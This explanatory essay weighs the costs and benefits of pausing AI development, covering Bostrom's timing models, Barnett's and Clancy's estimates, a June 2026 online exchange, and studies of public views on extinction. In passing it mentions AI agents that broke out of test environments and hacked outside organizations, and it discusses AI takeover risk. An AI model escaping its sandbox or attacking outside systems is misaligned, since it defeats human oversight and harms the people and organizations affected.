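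On LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint about preferences. He pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom answered that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. He said he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own, but its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more complicated view. Kulveit also complained that the analysis leaves the decision to a social planner. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final choice about an operation and still want someone to analyze the risks. But a launch, unlike an operation, would also risk the lives of people who had refused it.

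Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the paper's moral view to that of a sociopath willing to kill anyone who stands in his way. He argued that earlier generations who followed it would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments already do much less for people not yet conceived than for living citizens, and may harm future people on balance by leaving them large debts. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people, but said this was very different from not minding if humanity dies out, as long as everyone alive now is happy to the end.

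Another reader calculated how much that difference matters by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years, while life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008. Every launch date in Bostrom's basic timing table becomes at least four years later. If people would give up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case.

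In this model, a long delay does little net harm because safety improves while people wait, which makes up for most of the deaths. A person can therefore favor waiting a decade out of fairly mild concern for the unborn, without believing in astronomical stakes. The reader's result assumes that safety research keeps advancing, and if it stalled, the extra wait would achieve nothing.

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader used this to propose a deal that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% an extra 1,400 years. In the simplest model, this equals a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the deal horrifying, yet anyone who cares about future generations has reason to prefer it to the gamble, since somebody would survive to have children. Bostrom replied that the simple model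 shows only the effect on life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match.

Some readers thought Bostrom had left out other ways to live longer. He tried eight scenarios for progress in AI safety but never estimated how likely doctors are to extend life greatly without superintelligence, though he did test what would happen if they succeeded. In one scenario with a 50% risk, a collapse in death rates before launch lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to nearly 15 if people also discount the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%. Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine would be a good way to justify a longer wait. Someone who wants a long pause therefore has a reason to fund research on aging as well as AI safety.

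Another commenter objected that the models include no outcome worse than death. For example, a few powerful people might build an AI that obeys them and leaves everyone else in permanent servitude. The risk of such outcomes would give living people another reason to wait, but only if a pause reduced that risk.

### Barnett's two trades

Barnett also judges a pause by its effect on people alive today, since he thinks an AI takeover would replace humanity but would not leave the universe empty. He says he would accept a one-year delay that cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. The two delays compare as follows, given 8.2 billion people alive and 170,000 deaths a day.

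| Trade | Deaths during the delay | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| One year for ten points | 62 million | 820 million |
| Ten years for one point | 620 million | 82 million |

He is right about both, though his figure of nearly a billion deaths in a ten-year delay is too high at today's death rate. Correcting it doesn't change his conclusion. A pause breaks even if it lowers the risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point for each year of delay. A two-year pause that lowered the risk by two percentage points would result in 124 million deaths and save 164 million lives.

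These figures assume that AI would have prevented every death during the delay, including those from accidents and wars. If it could prevent half of them, a year's delay would have to remove only 0.38 points. The figures also count the death of a 90-year-old the same as the death of a child. That is fair if AI would give both centuries of healthy life. If it would give the 90-year-old only a few more years, the deaths during the delay are a much smaller loss than the deaths in an extinction.

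Delaying new treatments by a year would be no less harmful even if they took years to reach everyone, because the whole rollout would be pushed back by a year. But a pause would do less harm if something other than AI is holding medicine back. If that is the factories and supply chains Barnett mentions, pausing the training of new models for a year could delay cures by much less than a year, especially if medical researchers can keep using existing models.

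Barnett and most pause advocates agree on the arithmetic, so they must disagree about how high the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it. If the risk is 0.1%, removing all of it would save about 8 million people in expectation, which justifies a delay of about seven weeks. At Dickens's 30%, expected deaths are about 2.5 billion, as many as occur in 40 years at the present rate.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

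Governments already compare money with lives when they decide how much to spend on safety. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that this comparison justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters, even without appealing to future generations. They also argued that the longtermist case goes too far for a democratic government to act on, because it would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive today.

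A rough calculation for the United States supports their main point. Suppose the government values preventing one expected death at $10 million, which is close to the figures American agencies use. There are about 340 million Americans, so reducing the risk of extinction by one-hundredth of a percentage point would save 34,000 of them in expectation, which is worth $340 billion. If inspections, better security and safety research achieved that reduction, they could cost tens of billions of dollars and their benefits would still far exceed their costs, even counting only Americans alive today.

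A pause has to reduce the risk by more to be worthwhile if it delays cures. About three million Americans die each year. If AI would have saved them all, a year's delay would cost $30 trillion on the same valuation, roughly the annual output of the American economy. The pause would have to reduce the risk by about 0.9 percentage points to make up for this. A government could therefore pay for almost any cheap precaution that works, but it would need good evidence that a long pause reduces the risk substantially.

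### Growth against the risk of extinction

Faster AI could make people richer as well as healthier. Bostrom cites the economist Chad Jones, who argued in 2016 that it can be best to restrain economic growth for the sake of safety. Jones reasoned that people gain less from extra consumption as they get richer, an argument Aschenbrenner later applied to existential risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones considered a planner who must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer.

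To see why, suppose that each year of running AI makes everyone 10% richer from then on but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. At the start, people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. The planner should keep running the AI until that value reaches ten times a year's consumption.

- If doubling people's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them, the planner should run the AI for 40 years. Anyone who survived would be 55 times richer, but the total risk of extinction would be 33%.
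- If doubling consumption cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter, the planner should stop after four and a half years. People would be 57% richer, and the total risk would be 4.4%.

In this example, people who agree about the technology can disagree about whether a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable or reckless just because they value money differently.

Jones also found that the planner should accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates, since extra years of life keep their value better than extra money does. If extra money loses value quickly, Barnett's case for speed depends mostly on the evidence that AI will cure diseases and slow aging.

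### Which disagreements remain

In the break-even formula, leaving out future generations has almost the same effect as shortening the future from a billion years to about 130, because about one person in 130 dies each year. If the chance of a good outcome starts at 90%, a 90-day wait has to raise it by about 0.17 percentage points to break even, and a two-year pause by about 1.4 points. A twenty-year pause would have to raise it by 16 points, which is impossible because it can rise by only 10.

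The result is very different for someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone. If the chance of a good outcome is 5% without a pause, a twenty-year halt has to raise it by just 0.9 percentage points to be worthwhile, because people who die during the halt would probably have died anyway. The case for the international halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want therefore doesn't depend on cosmic numbers, as long as they are right about the danger.

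On this narrower view, we don't need to know how many stars people could reach, how long civilization would last, or whether the distant future would contain more misery than happiness. It also matters much less whether an AI civilization would be worth having, since the deaths of eight billion people would be just as bad for them whoever inherited the galaxies. A takeover that left everyone alive and comfortable would count as a much smaller disaster than on the impersonal view.

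Without the cosmic numbers, people would still disagree about how dangerous AI is, how quickly safety research advances, and whether a pause would put careless developers in the lead. They would also argue more about questions that hardly matter on a cosmic scale, such as how soon AI could cure diseases, how much to discount the future, and whether the old should have priority over the young. A pause of a few months or years could still be justified if the danger is substantial and the time is well spent. Removing the cosmic numbers mainly weakens the case for pausing for several decades among people who think the danger is modest.

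## Apply the tests to an exchange from June 2026

In June 2026 three people argued online about pausing AI, starting from an estimate that did not involve the cosmic future. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, published that April, the economist Matt Clancy had calculated what one year of slightly faster growth would be worth to Americans. Séb Krier took the result as a reason to require strong evidence before pausing AI. According to his Foresight Institute profile, Krier works on frontier AI policy at Google DeepMind and used to head regulation at the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence.

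Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, objected that people shouldn't count benefits over very long periods without counting costs over the same periods. Barnett answered that Bostrom's argument doesn't support a pause, and linked to the essay that sets out his replacement argument.

### How Clancy reached a trillion dollars

Clancy supposes that American income per person grows by 2.1% in one year instead of the usual 2%, then returns to 2% growth. Income per person is about $90,000, so the extra 0.1% is $90. People keep this gain in later years because growth continues from a higher level. The average American is about 40 and has 25 years until retirement at 65. Ninety dollars a year for 25 years is $2,250 each, or $765 billion for 340 million people.

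He then adds a gain in health. Life expectancy in the United States has been rising by about 0.1 years per year, so 5% faster progress adds another 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. The Department of Health and Human Services values a year of life at $282,000 or more. At $282,000, the 1.8 days are worth $1,410 per person and $479 billion in total. The gains in income and health together total about $1.2 trillion.

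This quick sum ignores people not yet born and doesn't discount later benefits. A fuller model that includes those people and applies a discount gives the same $1.2 trillion. That model runs for 300 years, according to Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), so even it covers a tiny part of the future Bostrom had in mind.

Clancy was writing about progress in general and didn't discuss AI policy. His post appeared on the blog of a $120 million fund at Coefficient Giving that exists to speed up progress. His boost amounts to moving progress forward by about 18 days, the time that growth of 2% a year takes to add 0.1%. Ord's question of whether advancing progress also brings the end closer applies to those 18 days too.

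### How much growth a pause would cost

To use the estimate against a pause, Krier would need to know how much the pause would reduce growth. One view in the discussion of *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the EA Forum, is that stopping AI would remove the source of nearly all growth. But a commenter expected growth comfortably above 5% a year even if AI stopped getting smarter in 2027, because people would still be finding uses for it in areas such as robotics.

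Clancy's method also assumes that developers never catch up after a pause. If they catch up within five years, each $90 of lost annual income adds up to $450 per person instead of $2,250. The chips and ideas that build up during a pause make its end dangerous, but they would also help developers catch up and so reduce the lost income.

It is also unclear whether Clancy's picture of 25 more working years would fit a world transformed by AI. In a summary of an interview about Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, Rodriguez and Cox write that even under a slowdown, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. People might still be much richer, but the value of extra growth would depend on who received the income.

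### The same years on both sides

The first test, Wiblin's, is that an argument should count gains and losses over the same period. Clancy's prices make it easy to apply. His boost to growth is worth $3,660 per American. If AI killed everyone, the average American would lose roughly 40 years of life, worth $11.3 million at $282,000 a year. A pause that gave up that much growth would therefore break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, or about one in 3,100.

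Suppose someone counts the lost income for 300 years, without discounting, but counts extinction only as the deaths of people alive today. The cost of the pause rises to about $28,400 per person, and to be worthwhile the pause has to remove 0.25 percentage points of risk, about eight times as much. Wiblin warned against this mistake. Extinction would also take the lives of the later people who would have enjoyed the extra income. If the population stays level, counting their lives too brings the threshold back to about 0.03 points.

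On these assumptions the length of the period hardly matters, because each year adds $90 of income to one side of the comparison and a year of life worth $282,000 to the other. Bostrom's calculation favors caution much more strongly because a delay in it loses a fixed number of years, however long the future is. In Clancy's, Americans who don't wait stay 0.1% richer for as long as growth continues. If growth eventually levels off, people who started 18 days late will reach the same income, the loss will stop growing, and a longer future will strengthen the case for waiting, as it does in Bostrom's calculation.

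Clancy's quick calculation passes Wiblin's test within its limited scope, since it stops at retirement and doesn't cover AI. An argument against a pause fails the test if it uses the $1.2 trillion from his article but leaves out the catastrophe the pause is meant to prevent.

Clancy had already weighed growth against catastrophe in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), which asks whether faster science is worthwhile if it also lets terrorists engineer pandemics sooner. If those pandemics never end civilization, they would have to kill an extra 0.13% to 0.15% of people every year to cancel out the benefits of science. That is more than three times what biosecurity experts' forecasts imply.

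Once Clancy includes extinction, the answer depends on how much the future is worth. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk of about one in 4,375 once the dangerous period begins. At that risk, starting the period a year earlier does more harm than good if the future beyond the reach of present trends is worth more than about 95 to 470 years of the world's current well-being. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, put the risk at about one in 625,000, which raises the threshold to between 19,000 and 91,000 years. Under either forecast, faster science is worthwhile if people count only the next few decades, but if they count a billion good years, it is a mistake unless it also shortens the dangerous period.

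### What a high bar would require

A pause also has to make a good future more likely, and we can't learn from Clancy's estimate whether it would. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a pause, because the most likely versions would set safety back badly. If he is right, we can reject a pause without estimating how much growth is worth.

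The estimate bears on how much a pause must reduce risk, not on how strong the evidence must be. Suppose a pause has a 10% chance of reducing risk by one percentage point and a 90% chance of doing nothing. The evidence that it works is weak, but the expected reduction is 0.1 points, about three times the break-even figure of 0.03. If the pause would instead add 0.1 points of risk whenever it failed to help, the expected reduction would be only 0.01 points, too little to justify it. Krier's high bar makes most sense as a demand for evidence that a pause won't increase the risk.

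Barnett offers another reason for a high bar, a "presumption of liberty". He argues that enforcing caution on a whole society takes coercion, and he can think of no case where a general rule of slowing down before momentous changes proved right. He doubts the world would be better off if Britain had industrialized much more cautiously. But nobody in the eighteenth century had good reason to think steam engines might kill everyone. A presumption of liberty justifies asking pause advocates for evidence, which some of them believe they have.

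About a month after the exchange, Krier's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested a way to set such a bar. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, he wanted companies to share new models with an American standards body 30 days before launch, and to coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light. This plan requires someone to look for evidence that a pause is needed, but doesn't require anyone to prove it in advance.

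Barnett's essay treats the distant effects of AI as unknowable but counts on large medical gains. Charlie Guthmann objected that when nobody can estimate the direction of an effect, that uncertainty should apply to the benefits as well as the harms. Guthmann added that a new drug takes at least about seven years to win approval, so even very capable AI in 2030 might not change the medicines people take until the early 2040s. Barnett can reply that a decade is easier to predict than a billion years. Another reader, Vasco Grilo, suggested that the amount of change limits how far ahead people can predict, so if economic growth became ten times faster, they might be able to see only years ahead instead of decades. Clancy's 25 years of steady extra income would then also be too far ahead to predict.

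### Whose lives are on the list

People who argue from the future also have to specify whose lives count. Clancy's quick calculation includes only Americans now alive, and his fuller model adds their descendants. Wiblin's demand therefore applies to people as well as years. Anyone who counts unborn Americans as beneficiaries of growth should also count them as victims of extinction. Likewise, a critic of growth can't count the deaths of eight billion people but the income of only 340 million.

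Barnett's replacement argument addresses only the loss of the future lives Bostrom describes, but the 0.03-point threshold comes entirely from the deaths of people alive today. Even if a civilization of machines flourished for a billion years, nobody on Clancy's list would receive $90 from it.

Barnett is still right that Bostrom's argument doesn't by itself support a pause, since it can't show that a pause would reduce existential risk. Wiblin doesn't need Bostrom's argument, because it's sensible to count both sides over the same period even if that period is 25 years.

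### Where the small probabilities come in

A cosmic argument becomes suspect when, like Pascal's mugging, it relies on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Neither side needs such an argument here. Clancy's trillion dollars comes from a small gain that he assumes nearly everyone will receive, and a one-in-3,100 reduction in risk is too large to count as a tiny chance.

It appears in Clancy's earlier report when he considers settling the galaxy. He imagines a one-in-a-trillion chance of a population a billion times larger than today's that lasts for billions of years. In expectation, this adds the equivalent of today's population living for at least a million years, which is more than ten times the highest threshold he calculated from the superforecasters' estimate. Someone who approved of faster science would then have to change their mind because of an outcome they considered almost impossible.

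Clancy doesn't follow the arithmetic that far. He estimates a 25% chance that the experts are closer to the truth than the superforecasters, a 50% chance that slowing science could still delay the danger, and a 50% chance that faster science wouldn't help end it. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. He admits that the losses in that 6% of cases might outweigh the gains in all the others, but he is reluctant to rely on models so far from historical experience.

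One of Clancy's reasons for trusting the superforecasters also matters for AI. The third of forecasters most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid strike or a supervolcano, would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. AI has little to do with these disasters, so Clancy suspects some people are more pessimistic in general. This is a reason to be careful with high estimates of AI risk, though it doesn't show which group is right about AI.

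Clancy concludes that governments and donors should usually pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals, with separate policies. With a pause on AI, those goals conflict, at least in the short run. He allows exceptions for fields whose dangers are unusually obvious, such as experiments that make viruses more dangerous. He also says he left AI out of his model partly because companies drive its progress, while his report concerns the academic system. His advice about science in general therefore doesn't settle whether AI should be one of the exceptions.

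### What is left without the long run

The last test counts only people alive now. On Clancy's prices, stopping all ordinary American progress for a year would cost about $73,000 per person, 20 times what his boost is worth. To be worthwhile, a pause that did this would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.65 percentage points. If AI would have raised growth to 10% and the pause held it at 5%, the cut would have to be about 1.6 points, assuming that health gains grow in step with income. If a pause cost only as much as Clancy's boost is worth, a cut of 0.03 points would still be enough.

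| Test | Result for the June exchange |
|---|---|
| Same period on both sides | Clancy's growth estimate can't count against a pause until the risk of catastrophe is added |
| Direction of the effect | The estimate gives no answer; a pause that backfires fails at any price |
| Whose future | Barnett's replacement argument removes the cosmic loss but leaves the deaths of living people |
| Tiny probabilities | None needed, unless someone brings in the settlement of the galaxy |
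| Without the long run | The dispute survives: a one-year pause must remove between 0.03 and 1.6 points of risk |

Krier was right that slower progress causes real losses, and that people overlook them because each person's share is so small. Wiblin was right about the accounting, and his rule doesn't favor a pause in advance, since pause advocates must also count the cures and income that a delay would postpone. Barnett made the better argument about Bostrom, but he already accepts that a large enough cut in extinction risk would justify a year's delay. He and Wiblin could use the same test for a one-year pause even if they disagreed about everything beyond this century.

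Knowing how much risk a particular pause would remove would do the most to move all three. If a year's pause were known to remove two percentage points, it would pass on Clancy's prices even if it halved growth of 10%. It would also pass on a count of lives, which requires a year's delay to remove about three-quarters of a point at today's death rate, or about 1.2 points on Barnett's higher figure of nearly a billion deaths in a decade. If the pause would remove only a hundredth of a point, Wiblin's rule would count against it, even if it reduced growth by no more than Clancy's boost adds. Nobody can observe the reduction in risk directly. But if companies adopted the waits of 60 to 90 days between models that Amodei has proposed, outsiders could at least check how many dangerous faults researchers found and fixed in that time, and how much growth was lost.

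## Decide whether to argue from cosmic stakes in public

Krier, Wiblin and Barnett could have had most of their June argument without mentioning any future beyond this century. Other people appeal to the cosmic future when they argue about AI policy, and critics accuse them of distorting the debate. Some object to that vision of the future, and others to what it might lead people to do or ignore.

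### Whether the two camps share one vision

The philosopher Émile Torres called the fight between accelerationists and longtermists a "family dispute" in a late 2023 Truthdig article, *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. On an imaginary map of ideologies five feet wide, Torres put the two about an inch apart and both about three feet from AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as biased algorithms, disinformation and the exploitation of workers. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use the label TESCREAL for a group of futurist movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres sees effective accelerationism as a variant of TESCREAL.

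Longtermism and e/acc do resemble each other. MacAskill, a leading longtermist, has written that if future people are well off enough, a civilization "twice as long or twice as large is twice as good". Verdon also wants a larger population spread across the stars, and both warn that stagnation is dangerous. Verdon says e/acc has no allegiance to biological bodies, but Torres points out that Ord and Bostrom also think keeping humanity as it is forever might waste its potential.

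People with the same goal can still disagree about how to reach it, and the disagreement is serious if only some of them think the approach is safe. Verdon puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI at "zero or near zero", while Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. Torres accepts that such differences are "not trivial".

The description also leaves out many people on both sides. Barnett argues for speed without relying on the far future, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a halt mainly to save people alive today. A voter who doesn't want to colonize the galaxy still needs to know whether advanced AI can be built safely. Torres's criticism is more useful as a reminder that most people have never agreed to colonizing the galaxy as a goal.

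The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a related charge in their book *The AI Con*. According to the summary in *Humanity's Gambit*, they think predictions of doom and of utopia both treat AI as godlike and differ only about what it will do. Meanwhile, the energy and minerals that AI consumes and the wealth it concentrates get less attention. Bender (2026) also argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match photographs of faces and write text.

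Anyone who proposes a pause should take Bender's point about the term seriously and specify which systems should stop. But that point doesn't establish whether those systems are dangerous. The agents that broke out of their test environments in July would have done the same damage whatever we called them. *Humanity's Gambit* expresses sympathy for Bender and Hanna's concern for neglected problems but argues that they dismiss the possibility of godlike AI too easily. A commenter added that people who fear AI and its other critics both think companies are spending vast resources on something harmful.

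### Whether enormous stakes could excuse extreme acts

Other critics worry that the size of the cosmic future could make harm to people alive now look unimportant. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that this happens once someone multiplies even a 1% chance by an almost infinite number of future people. It also argues that such calculations favor dangers that are easy to model. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone, but longtermists give this route to disaster much less attention than misaligned AI.

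The same multiplication could tempt someone to excuse coercion or violence. Bostrom's arithmetic implies that even a tiny improvement in humanity's chance of survival can be worth more lives than there are people alive today. Someone who considered nothing else could decide that sabotaging a data center, or jailing people for publishing research, was justified. An accelerationist could use the same calculation to dismiss the harm that rapid development does to people.

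One reply is that extreme acts can backfire. Most plans for a pause need rival companies and governments to cooperate, and violence by supporters would make that harder and turn the public against them. On this arithmetic, a one-in-a-million chance of ruining an agreement matters as much as a one-in-a-million chance of securing one.

That reply won't restrain someone who is sure the plan will work, so people also need a moral limit on what they may do to others, however many might benefit. Loi and colleagues are right that a simple sum of expected value doesn't allow for such a limit. But people can care about future generations without deciding everything that way, just as doctors can care about saving lives without killing one patient to give organs to five others.

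Governments need limits too. Officials who believed the fate of the galaxies depended on their ban could justify almost any surveillance to enforce it, which would make Bostrom's fear of a totalitarian enforcement system more realistic. They would have less freedom to do this if courts could review their decisions and the law expired unless legislators renewed it.

### Why leaving out future people also distorts the debate

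A debate about only the deaths of people alive today leaves out the loss of later generations, which many people consider part of what makes extinction bad. Loi and colleagues accept that future individuals matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world, but they object to the mathematics that longtermists have added to this idea.

The public also seems to care about what comes after them. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people why extinction would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. A speaker who mentions future people is therefore raising a familiar concern, although few listeners will have thought about galaxies full of digital minds.

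If people who dislike cosmic visions refuse to discuss the distant future, the enthusiasts will have the subject to themselves. Joshua Achiam, the head of mission alignment at OpenAI, complained in 2025 that the left had abandoned discussion of humanity's long-range future to the right. Kagan-Kans largely agreed with him in *The left is missing out on AI* (2026).

### How people judge extinction when they think about the future

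The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction would end the human future. He expected most people to disagree.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people consider extinction uniquely bad. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Those who chose the second difference considered extinction uniquely bad.

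One group of participants read only the three outcomes. A second group was also reminded that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, but could not recover from extinction. A third group was told that survivors would eventually have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows how many in each group considered extinction uniquely bad.

| What participants read | British sample (1,251 people) | US sample (855) | Oxford students (196) |
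|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| A reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| A promise of a long and much better future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The British and American totals include two other groups. One read about a catastrophe that killed all zebras, and the other read about one that made everyone sterile. In Britain, 44% of the first group considered the extinction of zebras uniquely bad, and 47% of the second said the same of universal sterility. The sterility result was weaker in the American sample, at 29%, and might have been due to chance. Schubert and colleagues infer that when people picture billions of deaths, they focus on the victims and neglect what happens afterward.

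The percentages leave out anyone who gave an unexpected ranking, but this doesn't explain the effect. As a share of everyone in the three British groups, the figures are 19%, 39% and 67%.

A few sentences of text produced these large changes, which supports the view that people overlook the future unless someone mentions it. But the promise of utopia assumes that the distant future would be good, which many people dispute. The reminder is a fairer test. With it, people in Britain split about evenly, and most Americans still didn't consider extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues also ran the test on 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% considered extinction uniquely bad even without a reminder. People who work on existential risk may therefore misjudge how obvious their premise is to everyone else.

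A change in moral judgment may not change what people want governments to do. Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century to become society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. Answering the city question first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when participants then chose between spending on preventing extinction and spending on problems such as healthcare and education, the two groups had almost the same preferences. On a scale from −3 to +3, where higher numbers favored preventing extinction, the average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

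In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences. This didn't change their priorities either, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% among people without the training. A speaker who explains Bostrom's arithmetic may therefore not persuade listeners to adopt his priorities, even if they understand it. But Coleman and colleagues ran both experiments in early 2023 and asked about extinction from all causes, so reactions to AI may now be different.

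### Whether talk of extinction distracts from other harms

*Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk makes people worry less about present harms. In 2024 they ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

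The headlines about existential risk did make people more worried about it. They raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and did not clearly change in the third. In every group in the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

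One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. After correction for multiple comparisons, this difference fell just short of statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence is therefore against a consistent distraction effect on the public.

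Loi and colleagues complain about a different kind of distraction, in which existential risk takes money and staff away from other work. An experiment with headlines can't measure how foundations spend their budgets. Loi and colleagues also say companies like long-term risks because preparing for them doesn't threaten current business. That may be true of a company that pays for safety research while racing to build AI, but a pause would cost it sales.

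### Messages that might lead people to act

Many people agree with warnings about extinction. The 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In a poll of 1,001 US voters that July, 70% agreed with it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In another 2023 poll, about 60% supported a six-month pause, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

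People who agree with a message don't necessarily act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score.

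Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find it hard to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have experienced. They add that online searches for AI regulation stayed near zero after the extinction statement, then rose in August 2025 with news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

Trippenbach and colleagues ranked messages against each other, so a message in last place might still persuade some people. The survey took place in October 2025, before AI agents had hacked outside organizations. The researchers work for advocacy and communications groups that need to decide which messages to use. Their results are a good reason to doubt that extinction is the best opening for a petition, but they don't show that mentioning extinction does harm.

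None of these experiments tests whether adding the cosmic future to a message about extinction changes support for a pause. Schubert and colleagues come closest, but they asked how bad an unspecified catastrophe would be. Trippenbach and colleagues had no separate theme for the cosmic future or for a pause, and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines were about extinction. We therefore don't know whether talking about the cosmic future gains or loses support for a pause, or for faster development. A direct test would give three groups the same case for a two-year pause based on living people, adding a paragraph about future generations for the second group and one about settling galaxies for the third.

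### Whether cosmic stakes appear in the case for new laws

The Center for AI Safety's statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war and doesn't mention space or the size of the future. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organizations called for binding safety standards in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI 2026). They warned of "plausibly existential risks to humanity" but based their case on recent incidents, whistleblower reports, national security and the future of American communities.

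Three bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing advanced models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to authorizing a slowdown, because it would let a government body require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

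The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, argue for it without mentioning extinction or the far future. In an announcement from Congresswoman Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs cites threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security. Maloy, her Republican co-sponsor, says companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before wide release.

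Critics could answer that cosmic ideas influence policy through the people who work on it. Loi and colleagues describe a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, that placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence of access, but it doesn't show that a belief about the galaxies changed a law. Still, people are more likely to suspect hidden motives when advocates don't disclose their reasons.

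### A position that relies on neither camp's vision

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional customs and the time organizations need to change. Kapoor and colleagues think many AI executives believe in the power but ignore the obstacles, and that some of the industry's strongest critics do the same when they treat slowing AI down as the main way to keep society safe.

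In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected "both utopian and dystopian visions" of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. With Bommasani, they now describe advanced AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but oppose preserving existing arrangements for their own sake.

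They use medicine as an example. AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years, so they ask how to make trials faster and more efficient. If they are right, better trials might help patients more than faster AI. Their position doesn't require an estimate of how many people could live in space.

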